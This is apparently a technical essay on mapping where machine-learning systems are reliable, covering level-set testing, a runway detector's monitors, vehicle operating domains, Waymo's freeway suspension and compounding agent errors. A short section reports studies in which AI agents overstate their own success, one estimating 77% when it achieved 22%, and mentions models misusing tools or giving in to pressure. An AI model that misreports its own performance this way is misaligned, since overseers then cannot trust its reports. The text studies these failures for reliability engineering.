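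A company that accepted only prompts resembling its fine-tuning data would block most of the prompts the original model handled well. If it also accepted everything the original training data covered, it would accept questions that the model answers worse after fine-tuning. The Llama model gave no misaligned answers to the test questions before fine-tuning and many afterwards, although the new data were only about finance. Tests run before fine-tuning cannot establish where such a model is still reliable, even on subjects the new data never mention.

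## Estimating the competent region from labelled tests

A developer can estimate the competence region directly by running the model on inputs with known answers and recording its errors. The region is a level set of the expected error r(x), so the developer can apply level-set methods, using measured errors in place of the data density. Subgroup discovery estimates the region from errors already recorded. If only a few new tests are practical, the developer can choose them one at a time and concentrate them where earlier results leave the region's boundary unclear.

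### Choosing each test

Gotovos, Casati and colleagues (2013), in *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation*, wanted to map where algae in a lake exceed a given concentration, using as few measurements as possible. The same method works for a model's errors, with test conditions, such as a certain brightness and distance, in place of positions in the lake. Each measurement is then the model's average error on a batch of labelled images taken under one condition.

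The method uses a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions. The user chooses a kernel k(x, x′), which sets how strongly the errors at two conditions are correlated and usually falls with the distance between them. After some tests with results y, the process gives every condition x a mean and a variance:

μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

s²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k(x)

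K contains the kernel values between tested conditions, k(x) contains those between x and the tested conditions, I is the identity matrix and σ² is the variance of the measurement noise. The mean is a weighted sum of the test results, usually with the most weight on nearby tests. The variance is small near tested conditions and large far from them.

The confidence interval for the error at x is μ(x) ± √β · s(x), where β sets the level of confidence. The algorithm intersects it with all earlier intervals for the same x, so the interval can only shrink. Let l(x) and u(x) be its ends, τ the tolerance and ε a small margin. The algorithm then applies these rules in order:

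- If l(x) > τ − ε, the condition is outside the competence region.
- If u(x) ≤ τ + ε, it is inside.
- Otherwise it stays undecided.

The next test goes to the undecided condition with the greatest ambiguity:

a(x) = min( u(x) − τ, τ − l(x) )

Suppose the tolerance is 10% and the margin is 1%. A condition with an interval of 2% to 8% is inside, and one with 15% to 30% is outside. Two others, with intervals of 5% to 20% and 1% to 19%, are undecided. Their ambiguities are 5 and 9 percentage points, so the algorithm tests the second next. It stops when no condition is undecided. Because of the margin, it may accept conditions with an error of up to 11%. A developer who cannot allow more than 10% should set the tolerance to 9%.

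Gotovos and colleagues tested the method on chlorophyll in Lake Zurich and on the response times of internet servers around the world. It clearly beat a rule that always measures the most uncertain point. That rule wastes measurements where the exact value is uncertain but plainly on one side of the threshold.

### Smoothness and the number of conditions

If the error function really is a random draw from the chosen Gaussian process, the algorithm classifies every condition on a finite list correctly to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. For a common smooth kernel and d conditions that vary, a sufficient number of tests T satisfies

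T / (ln T)^(d+2) ≥ C/ε²

where C depends on the kernel, the set of conditions and δ. If C/ε² were 1, T would be about 5,500 for two varying conditions and 10^20 for ten. Gotovos and colleagues call their bound fairly conservative, and in practice they used narrower intervals than it requires.

The kernel matters more than a reader might infer from the bound. The formula for s²(x) does not contain the results y, so a surprising result does not widen the intervals unless the user re-estimates the kernel. Suppose a camera system has an error of 1% when the sun is 10° or 20° above the horizon, but glare raises it to 80% at 15°. With a kernel that assumes slow changes, the algorithm could mark 15° as inside the competent region without testing it. *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models* (2026) describes Gaussian processes as a tool for quantities that are at least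 continuous.

Zanette, Zhang and Kochenderfer (2018) developed a related method that keeps exploring even if the kernel is wrong. Their guarantee is asymptotic, so a developer cannot use it to determine how much the method could have missed after a given number of tests.

With hundreds of varying conditions, the usual rules for choosing tests also stop working. Almost every point is far from all the tests, so the uncertainty is nearly the same everywhere and the choice becomes close to random. *High-dimensional Level Set Estimation with Trust Regions and Double Acquisition Functions* (Ngo, Phan Trong and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a set of small boxes, each with its own Gaussian process. Each box moves towards the point where the predicted value is closest to the threshold. It grows if its values lie on both sides of the threshold and shrinks otherwise, and the algorithm replaces boxes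 that become too small.

On most of eight problems with 10 to 1,000 dimensions, this method was at least as accurate as the alternatives. In the two 1,000-dimensional problems, the older straddle rule, which is similar to the ambiguity rule, found almost none of the region above the threshold. However, many of the test problems were standard mathematical formulas, and a neural network's errors may be much less regular. The theoretical guarantee covers only points outside the boxes, which take up very little volume but contain the predicted boundary.

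### A runway detector

In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) applied this kind of testing to a neural network that finds the runway in an aircraft's camera image. They searched over two numbers, the angle of the approach (1 to 7 degrees) and the distance to the runway (0.1 to 4 nautical miles), rather than over all possible images. A flight simulator produced the image for each pair. A test counted as a failure if the network missed the runway.

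They also needed a model of how often each approach occurs in use. They assumed a bell curve for the angle, centred on 3 degrees with a standard deviation of 0.5, and gave shorter distances more weight. Each round had one test to explore an uncertain area, one to refine the predicted boundary between success and failure, and one to sample the predicted failure region. They favoured likely approaches in early rounds when choosing the first two tests, and in every round when choosing the third.

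All three kinds of test are useful. In a trial with two separate square failure regions and 90 tests, the estimated failure probability was off by 94% when the tests only refined boundaries, because the search can stay near one region and miss the other. Using all three kinds reduced the error to 4%.

The runway detector failed 571 of 999 tests. This is not its failure rate in use, because the algorithm was looking for failures. To estimate that rate, Moss and colleagues used the fitted Gaussian process to predict success or failure at every point xᵢ on a fine grid and weighted each point by its probability p(xᵢ) in use:

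P(failure) ≈ Σ p(xᵢ) · g(xᵢ) / Σ p(xᵢ)

Here g(xᵢ) is 1 for a predicted failure and 0 otherwise. The estimated failure probability was 0.58%, so 999 randomly chosen approaches would have produced only about 6 failures, too few to trace a boundary. On three artificial problems where the true failure probability was known, the method's estimates were within 1% of it after 999 tests, while tests at uniformly random points gave errors of 5% to 26%.

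Nobody knows the true boundary for the runway detector itself. The map covers only angle and distance, so it cannot show what happens in fog or at an unfamiliar airport. Moss and colleagues stress that the 0.58% figure depends heavily on their assumptions about how the detector will be used, and that someone still has to check the simulator against real flights.

### Shrinking a learned safe set

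Engineers who design robot controllers similarly want to find the set of states, such as positions and speeds, from which the robot can still avoid a crash. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes this set as a level set of a value function V(x), the robot's smallest distance to failure if it steers as safely as possible. For simple systems, engineers can calculate V on a grid. With more than about six state variables, the grid becomes too large, so they train a neural network to approximate V.

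The network makes mistakes, and some states in its safe set may lead to a crash. Feng, Qiu and Bansal (2025), in *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis*, correct for this with conformal prediction. They compare the network's values V̂(x) with simulated outcomes and raise the cut-off from 0 to a number δ, keeping only states with V̂(x) > δ. They choose δ so that, with very high confidence,

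P( x is unsafe | V̂(x) > δ ) ≤ 0.001

The table shows how much of the state space remained after this correction, for networks trained with an earlier method and with their own.

| System | Variables | Earlier method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone moving up and down | 3 | 0% | 24.6% |
| Racing car on a track | 7 | 0% | 76.1% |
| Quadrotor near a pillar | 13 | 71.3% | 93.7% |
| Artificial test system | 40 | 38.2% | 97.1% |

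For the simple drone, the true safe set is 26.2% of the space, so the new method lost little of it. The earlier method produced a value function so inaccurate that the correction removed its entire safe set. The correction adjusts only one number, so it can make a set trustworthy in any number of dimensions, but it can't make an inaccurate set useful.

The limit of 0.001 applies to an average over states drawn uniformly from the chosen range, and a real robot might pass through the remaining unsafe states more often. The guarantee also assumes that the simulated dynamics are correct.

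The sample size for such a correction depends mainly on the precision required. In *SAVER*, Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues (2024) looked for a circle containing 99.9% of a network's outputs, with 99.9% confidence. One method, which puts the boundary at the most extreme sample, needs 12,510 samples and gave a radius of about 16,200 in their example. Another, which estimates the whole distribution to within 0.1 percentage points, needs 3.8 million samples and gave a radius of about 770, although that circle could contain up to 0.1 percentage points less of the outputs than the target. Using fewer samples can therefore make a region much larger than necessary.

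### Predicting another model's success

Angle and distance are natural coordinates for a runway detector, but questions to a language model have none. An assessor is a second model that predicts the probability that the first model will answer a new question correctly. It is trained on past questions and on whether the first model answered each one correctly, so nobody has to choose coordinates by hand.

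The choice of the assessor's features matters a great deal. Zhou and colleagues describe each question by its demands on 18 scales, each running from 0 to "5 or more", such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural sciences and how unusual the question is. A nineteenth number measures how hard it is to guess the answer. GPT-4o assigned the scores from written instructions, and their correlation with scores agreed by five people averaged 0.86 across the scales.

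The same scales can describe a model's ability, which is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time when no other demand is higher. The largest Llama 3.1 model had an ability of 4.3 in natural sciences, so it was slightly more likely than not to answer a level-4 question correctly.

Zhou and colleagues collected 15 language models' answers to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. For each model, they trained three assessors. One used the 19 numbers, one was a language model fine-tuned on the question text, and one used the average of standard word embeddings. The table shows how well each assessor separated correct answers from wrong ones, measured by AUROC and averaged over the 15 models with more weight on the accurate ones.

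| Test questions | Demand scores | Fine-tuned language model | Word embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the same tasks | 0.839 | 0.840 | 0.805 |
| From new tasks | 0.810 | 0.788 | 0.740 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.692 | 0.480 |

On familiar tasks, the question text predicted success as well as the demand scores did. On new benchmarks, predictions from word embeddings were slightly worse than guessing. Word embeddings mainly capture a question's topic, and a topic associated with success in one benchmark can be associated with failure in another. A boundary based on distance in the same embedding space could have the same weakness.

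The demand scores also lost accuracy on new benchmarks, especially for the strongest models. For OpenAI's o1, the AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.71. Zhou and colleagues point out that the benchmarks make different demands, so leaving one out can remove a whole region from the assessor's training data. The researchers also had few questions hard enough to make o1 fail reliably. An assessor therefore has its own competence region, which depends on the tests its developer has collected.

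### Asking the model itself

Asking a language model whether it will succeed would take less work than testing it. Barkan (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that every model tested was overconfident, though most did better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would complete from tasks they would fail. Newer and larger models were generally no better at making this distinction, except within the Claude family. Several leading models became more overconfident as they worked through tasks with many steps. Some models, but not all, became more cautious after failing.

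Agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions, can greatly overestimate how often they succeed. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), a Gemini model that had just finished a set of tasks estimated its success rate at 77%, when the true rate was 22%. Asking models to look for faults in their work reduced the overconfidence but did not remove it.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked whether such predictions reflect any self-knowledge. They studied behaviour, such as giving in to pressure or misusing a tool, rather than success. When models predicted their own behaviour directly, the correlation with what they did was only 0.04. Showing them the exact test items raised it to 0.24, but asking the same question about "capable AI agents in general" gave 0.28. Fine-tuning a model on its own record improved some narrow predictions, but it also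 changed the behaviour the model was predicting.

An overconfident model can still be useful if it is more confident when it is right. Suppose it succeeds on 60% of the tasks where it reports 90% confidence and on 20% of those where it reports 70%. Both confidence levels are too high, but the model still succeeds more often when it is more confident, so labelled tests can be used to choose a confidence cut-off.

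### An abstention threshold with a guaranteed error rate

Any score can serve for this, including an assessor's prediction, a softmax probability or a model's own estimate. But a developer who tries many thresholds on the same labelled data and picks the best one may be picking one that did well by chance. In 2021, Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues published a general solution called Learn Then Test. For each threshold, it tests the hypothesis that the error rate is too high, and it uses the threshold only if the test rejects that hypothesis.

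Suppose the limit is a 5% error rate among the answered questions and the developer wants 95% confidence. There are 1,000 labelled questions that nobody used to build the model or the score. In one version of the method, the developer fixes the order of the thresholds in advance, from strictest to loosest. For each threshold, the p-value is the probability of seeing so few errors if the true rate were exactly 5%:

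p = P( Binomial(n, 0.05) ≤ k )

where n is the number of questions answered and k the number of errors.

| Threshold | Answered | Errors | Observed error rate | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest | 200 | 2 | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| Second | 400 | 10 | 2.5% | 0.9% |
| Third | 600 | 20 | 3.3% | 3.2% |
| Loosest | 800 | 36 | 4.5% | 29% |

The developer goes down the list and stops at the first p-value above 5%, so the model uses the third threshold and answers about 60% of questions. The loosest threshold fails despite its observed error rate of 4.5%, because a threshold with a true error rate of 5% would do at least that well 29% of the time. The developer doesn't need to correct further for trying several thresholds, because the procedure can choose a bad one only if it accepts the first bad one on the list, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

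The guarantee covers the average error over the questions the model answers, when they come from the distribution that produced the 1,000 questions. Suppose 95% of the accepted images come from daytime, with an error rate of 2%, and 5% come from night, with an error rate of 40%. The average is 3.9%, which meets the limit. If the company starts a night service and half the accepted images come from night, the average rises to 21% with the same model and threshold. The developer could calibrate day and night separately, but no method can guarantee a low error at every input without further assumptions.

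### How many tests a map of conditions takes

Calibrating each condition separately soon requires a large number of labelled tests. If a model passes 299 independent tests under one condition, we can be 95% confident that its error rate under that condition is at most 1%, because a model with a 1% error rate would pass all 299 with probability 0.99^299, which is just under 5%.

Suppose ten conditions matter, such as weather, light, road type and speed, and each has three values. There are 3^10, or 59,049, combinations, called cells. Testing each cell separately would take 59,049 × 299 tests, or about 17.7 million. At one simulated test per second, the tests would take 204 days on one machine. At one minute of human labelling per test, the labelling would take about 147 years of full-time work.

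Even this may not be enough, because the 95% confidence applies to each cell separately. If the true error rate were just over 1% in every cell, about 2,950 cells would still pass by chance. For 95% confidence that every passing cell has an error rate of at most 1%, a simple correction requires 1,392 failure-free tests per cell, or 82 million in total.

Requiring zero failures in 299 tests also rejects some cells where the model is competent. If the model's true error rate in a cell is 0.1%, it has a 26% chance of failing at least once, so the developer would reject about a quarter of such cells. Allowing one failure raises the requirement to 473 tests per cell but lets 92% of these cells pass.

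A developer who needs only the average error over one fixed mixture of conditions can stop after 299 failure-free tests from that mixture, no matter how many conditions vary. A more detailed estimate requires either millions of tests or an assumption that lets results from one cell count as evidence about another.

The Gaussian process relies on the error varying smoothly with conditions. If the error changes slowly with brightness, tests at two brightness levels also help estimate the error at levels between them. The glare example shows how this can fail. Smoothness is also of little help for conditions without a natural order, such as the make of a camera.

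Another possibility is to assume that every serious weakness comes from a single value or a pair of values, such as night with rain, regardless of the other conditions. A standard experimental design covers ten three-valued conditions with 27 cells in which every pair of values appears three times. Running each cell 100 times takes 2,700 tests and tests every pair 300 times. But if the model fails only when night, rain and a wet lens occur together, the tests may miss the failure because the 27 cells don't include every combination of three values.

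If conditions can be ranked from easy to hard, 299 tests in the hardest cell could cover all the others. This works for some physical limits, such as the distance at which a camera can resolve an object. It is risky for learned models because language models sometimes fail on questions that people find easy.

The developer can also test only the cells that users are likely to need. If 200 cells account for 99% of expected use, testing those cells takes 59,800 tests, and the model abstains in all others. This adds no assumption about the error in untested cells, but the model will refuse many inputs it could have handled. If use changes, it may refuse far more than 1% of inputs.

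For some properties, a mathematical proof can replace the tests in a cell. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides a network's input space into boxes and calculates limits on the network's outputs across each box. This proves some boxes safe and others unsafe, and the algorithm keeps splitting the undecided ones. If the safe boxes hold 97% of the input probability and the unsafe ones 1%, the probability of safe behaviour is between 97% and 99%. The method needs no smoothness assumption, but someone has to write the safety requirement as inequalities on the outputs. That is possible for a rule such as "never turn left when another aircraft is close on the left", but nobody can write them for recognising a runway in every possible photograph.

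Finally, a developer who updates the model may want to keep the old test results. Keeping them assumes that the update has not made the model worse in the cells that already passed, but narrow fine-tuning can make a model worse even on unrelated subjects. A few hundred new tests drawn from the whole mixture could easily miss a new weakness confined to a handful of the 59,049 cells.

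## Operating limits for vehicles and aircraft

A map of tested conditions needs a list of the conditions that matter and how far each may vary. For cars and aircraft, this list is called the operational design domain (ODD). Engineers write it, ideally before they collect the training data, and a regulator may have to approve it.

### Conditions written in advance

The term "operational design domain" (ODD) comes from road vehicles. SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines it in its standard J3016 as the conditions in which an automated driving system is intended to operate safely. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adapted the idea for machine learning in aircraft. Its definition, which Dario and colleagues quote, covers the conditions under which a learned component is "specifically designed to function as intended", including limits on environment, geography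 and time of day.

A written domain can be short. Automotive Fleet's *California Approves Waymo's Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2018) describes the state's first permit for testing cars on public roads without a safety driver. It went to Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, and allowed testing by day and night on city streets, rural roads and highways with speed limits of up to 65 mph. Waymo's current domain includes a map, and the company's *Advice Letter 0004* records that in November 2025 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved an extension to San Diego and Sacramento.

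Nobody could infer these limits from training data alone, because they also depend on what the system is for and where it is allowed to operate. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) proposes written domains for language-model agents and gives the example of a robot that can navigate a crowded hospital corridor but is not allowed to enter it at certain hours.

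Engineers then compare the ODD with the training data. Some training examples may lie outside the ODD, and some conditions it permits may have few or no examples. Where examples are scarce or missing, the developer can collect more data or narrow the ODD. The ODD records only where the system is supposed to work, so engineers still have to test whether it works there.

### Three monitors for a runway detector

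Dario and colleagues wrote an ODD for their runway-detection network. The runway must have distinctive markings and be fully visible, the light must be clear daylight without bad weather, and the aircraft must be in the landing approach cone of exactly one runway. Six numbers define the cone:

| Quantity | Permitted range |
|---|---|
| Distance along the approach | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles |
| Vertical path angle | −3.8° to −2.2° |
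| Lateral path angle | −4° to 4° |
| Roll | −10° to 10° |
| Pitch | −8° to 0° |
| Yaw | −10° to 10° |

This is a box like the simplest domain in chemistry, except that its limits describe a realistic landing instead of the smallest and largest values in the training set. Only 7,868 of the 12,212 synthetic training images in a public collection (about 64%) were inside the cone, so a box around all the images would have accepted approaches that the engineers had excluded.

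After some images were discarded, the network was trained on 6,410 images of 22 runways and validated on 1,458 images of five others. The written domain allows any suitably marked runway, so it covers far more runways than these 27.

They then built three monitors:

- The ODD monitor checks the six numbers, which an aircraft could get from position and motion sensors.
- The OOD monitor computes an image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges. It rejects the image if any of these is extreme compared with the training images.
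- The model-behaviour monitor uses boxes in feature space, like Outside-the-Box, and draws them around correct detections only.

The first two run before the network and the third runs after it. The main test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 new runways. Dario and colleagues counted an image as an error if the network missed the runway, placed its outline too inaccurately or reported a runway that was not there. The network made errors on 20.2% of the images.

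In the table, safety gain is the share of all images on which the monitor blocks an error. Residual hazard (errors let through) and availability cost (correct answers blocked) are also shares of all images. The last column, calculated from these results, gives the error rate among accepted images.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Error rate if accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
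| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Behaviour | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| ODD and OOD | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| ODD and behaviour | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
| OOD and behaviour | 7.1% | 13.1% | 20.2% | 18.0% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together, the three monitors blocked about half the errors, but they rejected 41% of the images. The blocked errors made up 9.7% of all images, compared with the 8.2% expected from rejecting 41% at random. The ODD and OOD monitors did barely better than chance, and only the behaviour monitor was clearly more likely to reject images that the model got wrong.

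Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other, because their combined gains come close to the sum of the separate ones. But random rejections would add up in much the same way, so this is weak evidence. The ODD monitor can still be useful, since it keeps the aircraft within the conditions that the developer intended and can test. But the network worked about as well on images outside the cone as on those inside it, with error rates of 22% and 20% respectively.

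A second test altered the same 2,212 images with five kinds of corruption at three levels of severity, making 15 altered sets. The ODD monitor could not detect any of these changes, because the aircraft's recorded position stayed the same. The written conditions exclude fog, but the monitor had no weather data, so it could not enforce that rule. The table shows some results for the other two monitors.

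| Corruption | Network wrong | OOD: errors blocked | OOD: correct blocked | Behaviour: errors blocked | Behaviour: correct blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, small | 28.1% | 23.8% | 57.2% | 6.6% | 8.5% |
| Fog, large | 29.3% | 28.1% | 66.6% | 8.0% | 9.0% |
| Frosted blur, medium | 38.6% | 6.0% | 13.4% | 6.2% | 10.8% |
| Defocus blur, large | 61.6% | 61.6% | 38.4% | 13.0% | 15.4% |
| Noise, small | 31.9% | 31.9% | 67.9% | 3.9% | 11.4% |
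| Noise, large | 81.6% | 81.6% | 18.4% | 4.7% | 8.5% |

The OOD monitor rejected every image in five of the 15 sets. This was useful with heavy noise, when the network was wrong on most images. With light noise, the monitor rejected almost every image, although the network was correct on about two-thirds of them. It missed most errors under medium frosted blur, probably because that blur changes the four image properties less.

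The behaviour monitor did poorly on corrupted images. Under heavy noise, the network was wrong on four-fifths of all the images but on only about a third of those the monitor rejected. This may be because the monitor examines the features of detected runways, so it has little to examine when the network detects nothing.

Dario and colleagues accept a high rejection rate for corruptions that are rare in practice, but they judge that the monitors currently block too many correct answers for use in safety-critical systems.

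### Checking what the network relies on

Aviation regulators aim for at most one catastrophic failure condition per billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone, with 95% confidence, would take about 3 billion hours without such a failure, or some 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. Regulators therefore also want evidence about how a system works. In its guidance for machine learning, EASA calls for monitoring a model's inputs, its outputs and its internal representation of the situation.

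*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* attempts the last of these for a network that locates the four corners of a runway. It breaks the network's internal activity into 512 recurring patterns, called atoms. The training images come from a flight simulator and three satellite image services. An atom that is active about equally often in all four sources probably responds to something they share, such as runway markings, while one active mainly in a single source probably responds to that source's colours or texture.

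Relying on the shared features does not ensure accuracy. The half of the atoms with the most even activity carried 82% of the weight in the final calculation, and the network's average error on test images was 4.4 pixels. A second network, trained from scratch, had almost the same share, 80%, but its average error was 7.4 pixels.

The monitor estimates the probability that an image contains the features the network needs:

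P(in scope) = σ( b + Σ βⱼaⱼ ), with b ≤ 0 and βⱼ ≥ 0

Here aⱼ is 1 if atom j is active and 0 otherwise, and σ converts the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. The constraints bias the monitor towards rejection by default, and each active atom can only make acceptance more likely. With just 34 atoms, the monitor separated image crops containing the runway from crops without it with an AUROC of 0.96.

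The rejected class consisted of crops with all four corners missing. Rejecting these is easier than predicting errors, so the result does not establish whether the monitor would detect a visible runway whose corners the network misplaces. How the atoms are sorted also depends on the image sources. If all four sources show clear skies, an atom that responds to clear skies could be mistaken for one that responds to the runway.

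### Learning an operating domain from simulation

Engineers can also use simulated failures to learn where a system is safe. *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy* (Torfah, Junges and colleagues, 2021) describes how to generate runtime monitors in this way with the VerifAI toolkit, using an aviation example. In later work on simulated driving, the group defined the operational design domain (ODD) as the conditions under which using a learned component does not endanger the whole system. This definition is closer to a competence region than to a list of intended conditions.

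The method treats the vehicle as a black box. An engineer simulates many trips and labels each one by whether the vehicle met a safety requirement, such as staying in its lane. A learning algorithm then looks for a rule that predicts violations from quantities the real vehicle could measure. Next, the method searches for simulated trips on which the rule is wrong, adds them to the training set and learns a new rule.

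The rules are restricted to measurable quantities because a car that cannot measure road friction cannot apply a rule about it. A rule also has to predict trouble early enough for the car to respond. At 65 mph, a car that needs five seconds to leave its lane safely will travel about 145 metres in that time. *Learning Predictive Monitors for Autonomous Vehicles Using Binary Decision Trees* (Cluitmans, 2025) applies a variant of the method that produces decision trees, whose rules an engineer can read and compare with the written domain.

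New simulations can then measure how often the monitor is wrong. By a standard bound, about 18,400 independent trips are enough to estimate its error rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. But if the engineer never simulates a closed motorway ramp, the monitor has no training examples of one, and the estimate does not cover that case.

A vehicle also needs a safe response when a monitor raises an alarm. *Competency-Aware Planning for Probabilistically Safe Navigation Under Perception Uncertainty* (Pohland and Tomlin, 2024) tested possible responses with a simulated lunar vehicle. With a single familiarity score for the whole image, the vehicle could only back up and turn. With a separate score for each part of the image, it could discard paths through unfamiliar areas and choose the best of the rest. This greatly reduced collisions with astronauts and equipment, which were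 absent from the training images. Familiarity was a good guide here because the unfamiliar objects were also the obstacles.

### Waymo's freeway suspension

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways* reports that the company had tested its cars over millions of miles on public, closed and simulated roads, and had worked out procedures with the California Highway Patrol.

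In April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix failed six times to recognise signs closing a freeway ramp and drove into planned construction zones, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* counts 13 such incidents in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo recalled about 4,000 cars and stopped freeway trips in May. After working on the problem, it began resuming them on July 29, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*.

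On November 11, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all freeways in the state. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that three cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 and that a separate incident had involved highway patrol vehicles. The DMV noted that cars had kept entering construction zones despite an earlier restriction and an attempted fix. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets too.

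The permitted domain had included these freeways, so a monitor that only checked the type of road would have let the cars continue. Engineers could add an exception for closed sections, but a car that does not recognise a closure sign cannot rely on the same perception system to enforce it. A list of planned closures from the highway authority would be an independent check, but it would miss a closure that police had set up minutes earlier.

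The DMV's restriction is much easier to enforce, because a car can look up on a map whether a road is a freeway. But it greatly reduces availability, because it also blocks all the freeway trips that the cars would have completed safely.

Even when a domain is well enforced, events can force a vehicle out of it, and there needs to be a plan for them. California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) for its proposed rules on heavy driverless trucks notes that police and road authorities may have to direct a vehicle onto a detour outside its normal route.

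### What a crash rate can establish

When a system operates in a fixed domain, its overall safety can be measured without mapping every condition in that domain. Waymo estimates that its cars had 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82% (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). The comparison covers 271 million driverless miles (Loupia, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, 2026).

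These figures imply about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,026, or 0.7 per million miles instead of 3.8. With 185 crashes, chance alone makes the rate uncertain by only about plus or minus 15%. That range doesn't include error from any mismatch between the human benchmark and the roads and traffic where the vehicles drove.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety counted 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers over roughly 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) gives crash reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. Differences between human drivers in the three cities could explain part of this variation.

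This is strong evidence about average safety over the miles Waymo drove, but very weak evidence about safety in any rare condition. Suppose a certain kind of road closure accounts for one mile in a million, or 271 of the 271 million miles. If the injury-crash rate there were 100 times the human average, we would expect only about 0.1 injury crashes, which would not noticeably change the total. Even zero injury crashes in those 271 miles would rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 11,000 per million miles, nearly 3,000 times the human average.

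Crash counts also leave out mistakes that happen to hurt nobody, such as driving into an empty construction zone. Waymo's cars can therefore have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers and still handle freeway closures badly.

A developer can measure performance in a rare condition by creating that condition deliberately. For example, Waymo could stage ramp closures until its cars had completed the 299 tests without failure that a 1% limit requires, but the result would apply only to closures like those it staged.

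## Setting the scope of an AI agent's deployment

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the agent plans, acts through its tools, observes the outcome and repeats. The operating limits of a car or an aircraft mostly describe its surroundings, but an agent's own actions largely determine what it encounters next, so a boundary for an agent has to cover sequences of events instead of single inputs.

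### Errors that compound

Before it acts at step t, the agent has a history of observations o and actions a:

h_t = (o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, o_t)

For an agent, the competence region is the set of histories from which its expected loss over the rest of the task is at most τ. Even with 10 possible actions per step, there are 10^20 sequences of 20 actions, so almost every long history is new.

The histories that occur also depend on the agent. In imitation learning, a model learns to copy an expert from recordings, which show only the situations the expert got into. The model's mistakes may lead somewhere else. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how costly this can be. Suppose each step costs between 0 and 1, and the model departs from the expert's choice with probability ε in the situations the expert meets. Over T steps, the expected total cost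 J satisfies

J(model) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives an informal argument for why the number of mistakes can grow with the square of the task's length. If the model has probability ε of making a mistake at each step, its first mistake comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). If it never recovers, all T − t + 1 steps from step t to the end of a T-step task are wrong. With ε = 1%, the model takes an average of about 0.5 wrong steps in a 10-step task and 37 in a 100-step task, which is about 70 times as many for a task ten times as long.

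The same paper proves that no algorithm can avoid quadratic growth without further assumptions. Growth can be even faster when actions vary continuously, as a steering angle does. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) constructs a worst case in which a small deviation grows by a sixteenth at each step until it reaches a ceiling. Over about 100 steps, that would multiply the deviation by roughly 380.

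Mistakes do much less harm if the agent can recover from them. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, consider the case where one wrong action adds at most u to the loss the expert would incur in finishing the task. If ε is now the error rate in the situations the model itself reaches, the extra loss over T steps is at most uTε. With u = 2, ε = 1% and T = 100, the bound is 2.

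To get a low error rate in the situations that an imitation-trained model's own actions lead to, developers can let the model act, record what the expert would have done in each situation it reaches, add these examples to the training data and train again. After several rounds, the data cover the situations the model tends to reach. A boundary around the expert's original recordings alone would exclude many of these situations, and could trigger an alarm only after the model had gone off course.

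### How often a long task leaves the validated region

Suppose an agent that is still inside its validated region has a 1% chance of leaving it at each step. The chance of staying inside for 100 steps is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the agent will leave the region in about 63% of 100-step tasks. Reducing that share to 5% would require a chance of about 0.05% per step, or one in 2,000.

Once the agent leaves the region, the tests no longer provide evidence about what it will do, though it may still succeed. The 63% also assumes that every task carries the same risk. If a tenth of tasks have a 10% risk per step and the rest have none, the average risk at the first step is still 1%, but only about 10% of tasks leave the region.

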